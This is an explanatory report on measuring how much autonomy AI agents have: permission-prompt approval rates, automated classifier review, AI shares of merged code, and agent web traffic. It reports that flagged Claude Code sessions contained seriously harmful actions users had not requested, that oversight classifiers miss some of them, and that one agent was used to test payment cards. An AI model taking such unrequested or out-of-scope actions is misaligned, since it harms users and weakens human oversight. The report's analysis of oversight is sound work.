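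Human involvement also fell with task complexity, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes four hundred calls a week would make about three irreversible ones. This average may not apply to other industries, because software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls. A coding agent may edit files hundreds of times in one project, and each edit counts as much as one change to a patient's record by a hospital agent.

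### How much users let through

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so Claude can run shell commands without asking. This figure isn't directly comparable with February's auto-approval figures of 20% and 40%, because those were for users with different amounts of experience and the new one counts only the setting at the start of a session.

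Users can also write allow-rules, which let particular commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for the shell, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. The breadth of these rules matters more than their number. Allowing a code formatter adds very little to what the agent can do, whereas a rule that allows any command starting with "python" lets the agent do almost anything, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere.

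Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% have broad rules such as "python", but it is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly half have given Claude almost unlimited use of the shell. Otherwise, the share is about a quarter.

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier figure of 93%. An approval rate can't show whether people are careless, because even a careful reviewer should approve every command if all of them are safe. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read some requests. But developers may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and they have little reason to reject a harmless command.

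### The planted command

To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study in a special test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it had no harmful effect.

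Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and 110 commands would have passed both the tester and the reviewer.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose if something broke. A developer whose own customer database is at stake may be more careful. Participants in the experiment on user-written permission policies did much better, so 13.6% shouldn't be treated as a general estimate of human vigilance. The decline during sessions is consistent with fatigue, although the testers who got through fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

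Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. An AI model graded the harm. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, and people who choose automated review may do different work, the comparison doesn't show that switching from manual approval to automated review would reduce harm by more than half.

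Some independent evidence supports this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 21% said they approve requests by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time, but 48% said they read requests carefully. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and they may have overstated how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval shouldn't count as evidence that someone wants the agent to act alone, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

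The same caution applies to Anthropic's settings data. Some users who wrote broad rules may have wanted to delegate more, while others may only have wanted the prompts to stop. Anthropic published these figures while promoting a replacement for manual review, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise how badly people review commands. Its usage logs are probably accurate, but outsiders can't check them, and Anthropic chose which results to publish.

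### Why the new default breaks the series

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, lets Claude read files and edit those inside the project without a check, but sends most other actions, including shell commands, to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block them. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. Auto mode also sets aside the broadest allow-rules. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic cautioned against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

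On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except where users or administrators had fixed another setting. On 22 October it announced that most other Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week. Enterprise plans would get the new default later, after Anthropic notified their administrators.

Before August, a session ran without manual approval only if someone had changed a setting. Suppose that 30 out of 100 developers had changed it, and that 90 now work without manual approval under the new default. The agents of the additional 60 developers act with less human approval than before, but those developers may never have opened the settings. The share of developers working without manual approval therefore still measures the autonomy agents exercise, but no longer how much autonomy people chose to give them.

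Other indicators also become harder to interpret. The share of sessions that bypass all checks may fall as users move to auto mode, which could look like people taking back control even though they approve no more commands than before. Turns may grow longer because Claude stops less often for permission. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, but they only cover October 2025 to April 2026, so they can't show the effect of the change.

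The number of people who switch back to manual approval would again reflect an active choice. Anthropic could also estimate the effect of the default from its staggered introduction. If auto-approval rose by 50 percentage points on Team plans after 14 August but by only five points on Enterprise plans, where auto mode was still optional, the default would probably explain most of the difference.

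### Figures from OpenAI, GitHub and Cursor

The closest equivalent from OpenAI is *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can run commands and edit certain files but not use the internet. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. OpenAI's automated reviewer, Auto-review, approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and asked a person about the other three.

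Manual approval would therefore have covered 7.2% of actions even if the user had read every prompt. The reviewer's 99% approval rate is higher than the 97% for Claude Code's users, which is another reason not to treat a high rate as proof of carelessness. By April 2026, most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed for OpenAI's staff came from sessions with Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", but they give no percentage, and OpenAI's staff are not typical users.

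OpenAI has better figures on how much outside users delegate to agents than on how often they approve agents' actions. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) reports that 60.3% of Codex turns in a week of June 2026 used at least one external tool, and that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Someone supervising three agents has less attention for each but might still approve every important action.

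GitHub's published data also doesn't show how closely developers supervise agents. *87% Agent, 13% Human* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Illinois, covers 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, during one week in June. The sessions contained 774.7 million tool calls, about 57 each. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds cohorts for AI adoption* (2026) describes cohorts that group a company's developers by which agent products they use.

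When GitHub's coding agent proposes a change, automated workflows that may have access to passwords wait for a person to approve them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators remove this step. GitHub could measure approval directly by counting the share of projects that use the setting. Comparing products would still require a common definition of acting without approval. Ramel (2026), in *Hands On with VS Code 1 111 Autopilot Preview*, describes two settings in Microsoft's code editor that both approve actions automatically, but the agent still stops to ask the user questions under one and answers them itself under the other.

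Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that acceptance without manual review in Cursor, another coding tool, rose from 10% to around 40% in a month, and links the rise to the release of better models. The article's heading gives this as a share of AI-written changes, but its text gives it as a share of developers. The two shares could differ greatly, because a few heavy users can produce a large part of the changes. Cursor says its most active 10% of users account for nearly two-thirds of the text its models process.

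Product changes may also affect Cursor's figures. In *Agent mode no longer shows review/accept interface*, a user complained that a February 2026 version applied changes without showing the usual buttons to accept or reject them, and a reply on Cursor's forum confirmed that this was a known bug. There is no evidence that the bug caused the jump, but a bug like this can let changes through unreviewed even when the user hasn't chosen to skip review.

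By July, Cursor was also steering people towards automated review. According to *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, the prompt for approving a terminal command included a box, ticked by default, that turned on Auto-review for later commands. Replying to Paul_Boudreaux in *Run mode not respected*, Cursor called the box "an intentional nudge". Some users who appear to have chosen automated review may therefore have meant to approve only one command.

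## The share of production software written or merged by agents

When a developer approves an agent's command, the agent usually changes only files on her own machine. The change reaches other people after someone merges it into the main version of the code and deploys it (puts it into use). Developers normally propose changes as pull requests, sets of edits that colleagues can read before someone with permission merges them. Companies and researchers measure AI's share at different points in this process, but news reports often present the results as one quantity, the share of code that AI writes.

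### Five percentages from one month of work

Suppose the online shop now employs several developers. In one month, they and their AI tools draft 20,000 lines of code and open 100 pull requests. The shop merges 80 of them.

| Quantity | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Code suggested | AI drafts 16,000 of the 20,000 lines | 80% |
| Code written | Developers delete 10,000 of AI's lines, which leaves 6,000 of the remaining 10,000 | 60% |
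| Changes opened | Agents open 40 of the 100 pull requests | 40% |
| Changes merged | Agents opened 24 of the 80 that the shop merges | 30% |
| Changes merged with no human review | Agents opened 8 of the 80, and nobody reviewed them | 10% |

The shop could truthfully announce any of these five figures. They don't have to fall in this order, because the first two count lines and the others count pull requests. Agents that open hundreds of one-line fixes could have a larger share of the pull requests than of the lines.

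The 80% figure reveals very little about agents' authority, because a developer who deletes 10,000 suggested lines is still deciding what goes into the product. The 10% figure comes closest to measuring the authority agents exercise over the shop's software.

### What the companies count

| Company and date | AI's share | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2024 | Over 25% | New code that AI generated |
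| Google, autumn 2025 | 50% | New code that AI generated |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | About 30% | Code that AI generated |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | 70–90% | Code across the whole company |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude |

Fortune (2024) reported the first figure, which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave on an earnings call, and The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives the later two. Neither report specifies the unit, so the 75% could be a share of characters, lines or changes. The kind of work being counted has probably changed too. In 2024 AI coding tools mostly completed code as programmers typed, whereas Pichai now describes "agentic workflows" in which AI systems act with increasing autonomy.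 Google can count both as AI-generated code, although an agent makes many more of the decisions than a completion tool does.

Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, reports that engineers approve Google's AI-generated code. If they approve all of it, Google's share of unreviewed AI changes would be zero. As with permission prompts, though, an approval doesn't show how carefully anyone read the change.

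The Microsoft figure and Anthropic's January range come from Fortune (2026). Anthropic's May figure is the most useful in the table because the company explains it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers "over 80%" conservative because its system for attributing lines misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no person typed. Its leaders' estimates of 90% or more also cover scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the 90% claim when it first circulated in 2025, and part of the disagreement may have been about which code to count.

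The share written by agents can also rise without people writing less. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a fifth of those lines were not Claude's, that fifth would still be 1.6 times the engineer's total daily output in 2024. Claude's share can therefore reach 80% mainly because Claude adds so much code. Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

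### Finding AI-written code from outside

Researchers who can't see a company's records have two main ways to find AI-written code in public repositories. They can judge the code by its style, or they can look for traces the AI tool left.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) takes the first approach. The study trained a model to classify Python functions, which are short named pieces of a program, as written by people or by AI. It used 4,000 functions by people, many of them from 2018, before AI coding tools were available, and others written for comparison by language models including GPT-3.5-turbo. The newest edition, published in *Science* in January 2026, estimates that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions from US programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub, with lower shares in other countries.

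A classifier like this relies on coding style. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test for such detectors, lists very descriptive names, uniform comments and consistent spacing among the signals. A careful programmer with an automatic formatter can produce all of these, and a person who edits an agent's draft can remove them. *AICD Bench* therefore has separate categories for code of mixed origin and for code from models trained to imitate people.

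The errors can distort a trend as well as a level. Let *p* be the true share of AI-written functions, *s* the share of them that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of human functions that it wrongly flags. Then:

flagged share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose the classifier flags 90% of AI-written functions (*s*) and wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones (*f*). If AI writes 20% of functions, the classifier flags 26% of the total. Now suppose newer models write less recognisable code, so that *s* falls to 60%, while AI's true share rises to 50%. The classifier then flags 35%, so the measured share has risen by only nine percentage points while the true share has risen by 30. Researchers can correct for this if they know the current error rates, but that means retesting the classifier on code from each new generation of models.

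The traces that agents leave in pull requests are much easier to interpret. Some agents open pull requests from their own accounts, and others add a label or a line of credit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* searched for these traces in the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI, and found them in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study. The same search matched nothing from early 2024, before agents were in use, so false positives seem to be rare.

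But missed cases are probably common, because a developer can delete the credit line or paste the agent's code into her own change. Even a company's internal records miss some use. At one company that tracked both tool use and AI labels, 36 of the 113 developers with no recorded use of the two main AI tools had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) combines several detection methods to address this problem in a census of 180 million repositories.

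Code comments that mention AI are another trace of AI-written code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) used them to find 42,792 functions and other pieces of code that AI had probably written. This is a good way to collect examples, but it can't measure AI's share of all code because most developers have no reason to leave such a comment.

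The 17% and Anthropic's 80% are compatible because the first is based on public pull requests with a surviving trace of agent use and the second on lines in a company's production code, much of it private.

### Which of the agents' changes people merge

*AIDev* (2026), the main public collection of agents' pull requests, covers 932,791 pull requests in 116,211 repositories. It identifies them through the agents' own accounts, labels and commit metadata, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) uses an expanded edition of AIDev, downloaded in August 2026, with detailed records of 71,677 pull requests from six agents. Those records stop in October 2025, so they mostly reflect older models.

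Merge rates in this collection differ widely between agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that a pull request has an 84.3% chance of being merged if it comes from Claude, 73.5% if it comes from OpenAI's Codex and 43% if it comes from Cognition's Devin. The paper interprets Claude's rate as a sign of stronger performance. Another possible explanation is that people filter some agents' work before it becomes public. If the shop's developer runs an agent on her own machine, she can discard three bad attempts and open a pull request only for the fourth. If that one is merged, the agent's merge rate is 100%, but it would be 25% if the agent had opened a pull request for every attempt.

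The merge rate also depends on how a study treats pull requests that are still open. If people merge 60 of 100 pull requests, reject 20 and leave 20 open, the merge rate is 60% of all pull requests but 75% of closed ones. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* counts open requests as not merged. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looks only at closed requests, in projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). People had merged 6,774 of these 11,048 requests, or 61%.

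In 1,249 cases, or 11%, no person had left a comment. The share without human review may be lower, since someone may have read a change and approved it without commenting. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people made with AI received no explicit review before they were closed. Among these, changes from contributors who didn't own the code they were editing went through faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members. The reverse was true of changes people made without AI.

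*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* has the clearest comparison, because it counts a pull request as reviewed only if someone other than its author formally reviewed it. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI met this condition throughout the study, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. The difference disappears when the results are weighted by contributor rather than by pull request, so a few prolific people probably cause it.

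Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. Some of this decline comes from new projects entering the data, since the rate was about 40% in projects that were active throughout. These contributors' review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents, so AI does not explain the whole gap.

### A company that doubled its merged changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized software company's internal records to track 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools with no spending limit.

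It reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers over the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 46%, most of which built up as developers gained experience with the tools. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

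The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a target for merged changes encourages people to split their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-made rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly.

The low revert rate is mildly reassuring because it rules out a sudden collapse in quality. But developers revert a change only after they notice a serious problem, and He and colleagues point out that their measures miss outages and hard-to-maintain code. The company may also have labelled safer changes as AI-made more often than riskier ones.

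Review changed far more than merging did. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Near the end of the study, the company also started to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. If 32% of pull requests had no human review and only about 10% lacked the AI label, then roughly 22% to 32% of all pull requests were AI-made and had no human review. This estimate includes pull requests that developers never merged, and it comes from one company that pushed unusually hard for AI use. He and colleagues regard the company's gains as an upper bound for the industry.

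### Code that people never use

A merged change may still make no difference to users. The researchers couldn't directly count the features the company shipped because they didn't have its records of releases, the versions of a program that developers publish for others to use.

Suppose a company triples the number of changes it merges but publishes only 1.5 times as many releases. Each release then contains twice as many changes on average. Releases may have become larger or better tested, or developers may be producing code that hardly matters. If the number of users doesn't rise either, it becomes more plausible that the extra code hardly matters, although existing users may still benefit from it. AI can therefore account for a large share of code but have a much smaller effect on the software people use.

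The number of releases doesn't measure agents' authority either, because a single release can contain a million lines that agents wrote.

### One engineer and 64 agents

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript software. In May 2026, its creator used Claude agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). The translation took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

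Sumner first spent three hours with Claude on a translation guide and tried the process on three files. He then ran up to 64 agents at once. For each task, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents finished a first draft in about two days, but it didn't yet run.

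When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code himself. Early on, some agents ran commands that interfered with one another's work, so he told them not to use those commands. Later, when tests exhausted the machine's resources, he decided that instructions were not enough and had the operating system limit their memory and processing power.

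The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner would have had to read 64 lines a minute, day and night, to read them all in 11 days. He read many of them, checked that the reviewing agents were catching real mistakes, and relied on a test suite with more than a million checks. He merged the change himself after the suite passed on every platform.

A count of unreviewed merges would record this as one change that a person had reviewed, which is technically right but doesn't show how much Sumner delegated. A better record would include how many of the lines a person read and what other checks the change had to pass.

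Sumner says he wasn't yet confident enough to release the new version when he merged it, but Anthropic shipped it inside Claude Code from 17 June. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, or things that the rewrite broke, and says the team has fixed them all.

Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do the same work by hand. He is an interested source because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The case is also favourable, since he used a model Anthropic hadn't yet released and the test suite was unusually good. The online shop's developer could also start 64 agents, but without comparable tests she would have much less reason to trust the result.

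### Who may merge and who may deploy

An agent that writes most of a company's code may have no power to put any of it into use, because that requires permission to merge and deploy changes. Bun's team kept the decisions to merge and to deploy separate. At the online shop, merged code goes live automatically, so permission to merge is also permission to deploy. Agents that merged the same share of changes would therefore have much more authority at the shop than at Bun.

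A company could measure the authority it has granted to agents by listing the repositories behind its live products. For each one, it would record whether any agent can merge code, whether the rules require a person's approval first, and whether merging triggers deployment. Approval by another AI model shouldn't count as a person's approval. Automated review is useful, but Anthropic estimates that its own AI reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website.

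The corresponding measure of the authority agents use is the share of deployed changes that AI wrote and no person reviewed. No major AI company publishes it. Google and Anthropic announce how much of their code AI produces. He and colleagues' records give only a range for one anonymous company, and they cover changes opened rather than deployed. Public repositories show who merged a change but seldom when it went live. A company could calculate the share by matching its review records with its deployment logs, and it should report large changes separately so that a million-line rewrite doesn't count the same as a typo fix.

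## Agent traffic on the web

When an agent uses someone else's website, the site receives a series of requests for pages, images and other files. Many sites have another company, such as Cloudflare or Akamai, handle these requests first. The company's servers pass ordinary requests on to the site and block those that look harmful. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of the web is behind Cloudflare's network. Such a company can count requests to a huge number of sites, but it has to work out for itself whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent sent each one.

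### How a network identifies the sender

The easiest clue to what sent a web request is the user agent, a line of text naming the program. OpenAI's training crawler uses the name GPTBot, but anyone can put that name in a request. HUMAN Security, in *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), found that a significant portion of requests using the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots didn't come from those companies' infrastructure. Attackers use these names because many sites let well-known crawlers through.

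A network can check the name a bot gives against the IP address of its request. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents* (2026) includes many bots whose operators publish their addresses, so a request labeled "GPTBot" from an unpublished address is fake. The check works only when the bot runs on its operator's machines. Claude Code can also fetch pages from a developer's laptop, and nobody can verify those requests against a published list.

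A cryptographic signature works wherever the agent runs. The operator publishes a public key, the agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the network uses the public key to confirm who signed it. Cloudflare's proposal for this is Web Bot Auth. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on it, according to Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026).

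Most visitors don't sign their requests, so networks also score behaviour. They compare the technical details of a request with those a real browser would send, and look at how quickly and in what order a visitor opens pages. Akamai's *Securing the Agentic Storefront* (2026) describes "browser impersonators", scripts that pretend to be Chrome or Safari, and says that networks often catch them because many get some of these details wrong. A score is only a probability, so the company running the network has to choose a cut-off above which it counts a visitor as automated. The reported share of automated visitors depends on that cut-off.

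### Reading a site and acting on it

AI companies send several kinds of program to websites. Training crawlers copy pages in bulk for building models, search crawlers index pages for AI search products, and fetchers retrieve a page when someone asks a chatbot a question. Agents can also log in, fill in forms and buy things. Crawlers may slow a site down or copy work without paying for it, but only agents that take actions such as changing an account or placing an order exercise authority over another organisation's system.

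Published categories don't follow this boundary closely. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) has a category of "user action" bots, which access content as part of a task a user directs. A fetcher looking up a recipe and an agent ordering the ingredients could both belong there. The bot-defence company DataDome uses the term "AI agent traffic" even more broadly. It counted nearly 25 billion such requests in the third quarter of 2026, about half of them from two Meta crawlers, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026).

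The mix of fetchers and training crawlers also varies a lot between sites. In Search Engine Journal's server logs, the fetchers for ChatGPT and Claude made about 16,200 requests a day, nearly six times as many as the two companies' training crawlers. On Akamai's network, training crawlers make far more requests than fetchers. A site that people often ask chatbots about may therefore get most of its AI traffic from fetchers, while a shop with a large catalogue may get most of it from training crawlers.

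### What the headline shares count

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced in June 2026 that bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages. Observer reports that he hadn't expected bots to overtake people until 2027. The figure covers all automated programs, including ordinary search crawlers and scripts unrelated to AI, but SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) attributed all of it to "agentic bots". Cloudflare encouraged this reading in a blog post by Weiss and colleagues, which describes the crossing of 50% as a threshold for "agent traffic".

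Together, AI bots averaged only 4.2% of page requests on Cloudflare's network in 2025, according to VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data*. Their share would have had to rise nearly fourteenfold within months to account for all of the 57.4%. Much AI traffic also comes from crawlers. Weiss and colleagues report that 52% of requests from crawlers with a known purpose were for AI training in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025.

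PPC Land (2026) gives training crawlers 50.6% "of the total" and search crawlers 10.7%. These figures are easy to misquote because they must be shares of crawler traffic, not of all page requests. Together they add up to 61.3%, which is more than the 57.4% given for all bots combined.

Akamai made a larger mistake with its own data. Its report says that 48% of the AI bot activity on its network in the second half of 2025 was aimed at commerce sites. The press release, *Commerce Becomes the Epicenter for AI Bot Attacks and Agentic Fraud* (Akamai, 2026), instead claims that AI bots make up 47.9% of all commerce traffic. That can't be right, because *AI Pulse* (Emmons, 2025) found that AI bots were only about 1% to 1.5% of *bot* traffic at Akamai's US commerce customers. *Smash and Grab at Scale* (Gomez, 2026) similarly presents a 19% rise in all commerce bots as a rise in AI bots.

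Imperva, a security company owned by Thales, classified 53% of the traffic it observed in 2025 as automated, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*. Imperva considers most of that automated traffic malicious. Thales offers Imperva's report on a page that also promotes Imperva's bot protection.

| Company and period | What it counts | Result | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
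| Cloudflare, June 2026 | Requests for web pages on its customers' sites | 57.4% automated | Tools to block crawlers or charge them |
| Akamai, July–December 2025 | Requests that trigger an AI bot rule at commerce customers | At most 0.4% from agents | Bot management and web security |
| HUMAN Security, December 2025 | AI-driven traffic to a subset of its customers | 1.7% from agents | Fraud and bot defences |
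| Imperva, 2025 | Traffic its security systems observe | 53% automated | Bot protection |
| DataDome, September 2026 | Requests from agentic browsers across its network | 58.2 million in the month | Bot management |

All five companies gain if website owners worry about bots, and both of Akamai's errors exaggerate the role of AI. The small shares for agents are more credible than the large totals for automated traffic, partly because small shares do little to help sell bot protection and partly because they come from the full reports, where HUMAN and Akamai explain their categories. None of the companies has a random sample of the web, since their customers chose to buy protection and may attract more bots than other sites.

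### One day's traffic at the online shop

Suppose the online shop receives 1,000 visits in a day, where a visit is a series of requests from one visitor with no long pause between them.

| Visitor | Visits | Pages per visit | Page requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 4 | 3,600 |
| Training crawlers | 10 | 620 | 6,200 |
| Fetchers | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Agents | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 10,000 |

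Automated visitors make 64% of the 10,000 page requests but only 10% of the 1,000 visits. Agents account for about 1% of each.

Cloudflare's 57.4% automated share covers only requests for pages. Counting every file would change the share, because a browser also downloads the pictures and scripts on a page, while a crawler may take only the text. If people's and agents' browsers request nine extra files for each page and the other bots request none, the automated share falls to 17%. The 57.4% figure therefore shouldn't be quoted as a share of all internet traffic, let alone of visitors.

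High-volume crawling is one of the two main sources of error in these figures. If the training crawlers read every page on the shop's website twice, the automated share of page requests rises from 64% to 78%, while the agents' share falls from 1.2% to 0.7% even though their activity hasn't changed. A company that reported only the rise in the automated share might conclude that agents were coming to dominate the shop's traffic.

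The other error is to count agents as people. Suppose six of the ten agents work through their users' own browsers. The network could miss all six, because their requests come from home IP addresses, carry ordinary browser names and may use accounts the customer has already logged in to. The automated share would barely change, from 64% to 63%, but the count of agents would fall from ten to four. Help Net Security notes that controls for named bots don't cover agents that browse this way.

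Crawlers that only read pages add the most to automated traffic, while the agents that networks fail to detect often have access to a customer's saved passwords and logged-in accounts. The automated share of traffic can therefore rise a lot without agents gaining any authority, or stay flat while their authority grows.

### Whether more agents are acting

HUMAN Security has the best evidence because it records which pages agents visit. Agent traffic on its customers' sites grew by 7,851% in a year, though HUMAN warns that the 2024 volume was very low. Fortune (2026) cited this growth as evidence of a massive surge, but by December 2025 agents made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, compared with 74% for training crawlers and 24% for programs that collect current information for AI products.

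HUMAN's Solomon gave a much larger figure in *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), telling MediaPost that about 2% of the online traffic the company observed came from "agentic behavior". The 1.7% figure is a share of AI-driven traffic, which is only part of all traffic, so the agentic share of all traffic must be below 1.7%. He may have meant 2% of AI-driven traffic, or he may have been describing a later month than the report covers.

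Agents mostly read pages on these sites. In 2025, 77% of their activity was on product and search pages. Account pages received 8.8%, login pages 5% and checkout pages 2.3%, so about 16% was on pages where an agent could easily change something. HUMAN gives no such breakdown for 2024, but agent traffic grew so much that requests to account, login and checkout pages would have risen about thirteenfold even if every agent request in 2024 had gone to them.

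That supports a rise in agents that are in a position to act, at least among HUMAN's customers. It doesn't show how many of them acted, because an agent can open a checkout page to see the delivery charge and then leave. Counting completed purchases would require payment records. Some of the growth may also come from new products that are easier to recognise.

The newest figures also depend on how easily agents can be detected. DataDome recorded 12.5 million requests from agentic browsers in August 2026 and 58.2 million in September, according to Help Net Security. A third of September's requests came from Muse, Meta's personal agent, which became fully available only on 22 September. Excluding Muse, requests still tripled in a month. Muse runs a browser on a rented server, and 99.3% of its sampled requests came from cloud and similar infrastructure, where agents are much easier to detect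 than on a customer's laptop. If people switched from agents on their own computers to agents like Muse, the count would rise even if they delegated no more than before.

In the Muse sample, 8.9% of requests reached login, payment, account-creation, shopping-cart or form pages, and about four-fifths of these were for forms. A form might be a job application or a newsletter sign-up. These requests suggest that people use Muse for more than reading, but DataDome's figures don't show how many forms Muse submitted.

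Agents are also still rare compared with other bots. Emmons reports nearly 4 million agent requests to Akamai's US commerce customers on Black Friday 2025, the agents' busiest day. Akamai's bot counts for North American commerce averaged roughly 25 billion a day over that year, more than 6,000 times as many. At US retailers, agent traffic fell to its lowest point on Cyber Monday. Emmons suggests that shoppers use agents to compare prices while deals are changing, and need them less once they know what to buy. If so, most of these agents helped people decide what to buy but did not make the purchase.

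The figures therefore suggest that activity by agents that take actions has risen steeply from a very small base, and that reading has increased much more by volume. They don't support the claim that agents make most of the web's requests. A PitchBook analyst who studies agent traffic told Fortune that there were many "missing pieces of information", even though much of the data pointed in the same direction.

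A small number of requests can also be important. HUMAN Security describes someone using an AI browser agent to test payment cards at an online shop. In two sessions the agent tried to add a card 11 times and to pay six times, then turned to loyalty points when the cards failed. These 17 attempts would not stand out in a traffic chart, but they are better evidence of the authority agents exercise than a far larger number of page views by a crawler.

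### What signed requests would make countable

If all agents signed their requests in the same way, networks could count them without guessing from addresses and behaviour, and competing companies could apply the same rule. Akamai works with Visa on identifying shopping agents, and Visa's protocol builds on Cloudflare's proposal, so Akamai and Cloudflare could in principle report the same agents in the same units.

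The signature would have to identify the product, not just the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both operate crawlers and fetchers as well as agents, so a single key for each company would combine all their traffic into one total again. With a separate key for each product, a network could publish the number of requests and visits by acting agents alone.

Sites could then match signatures with their own records of what visitors did. If visitors submit 50 forms at the online shop in a day and signed agents submit four of them, agents would account for 8% of submitted forms, although they make only about 1% of page requests. The shop could work out the same share for changed passwords or cancelled orders, and a network could add up the results across its customers. These shares would measure the authority agents exercise far better than any share of traffic.

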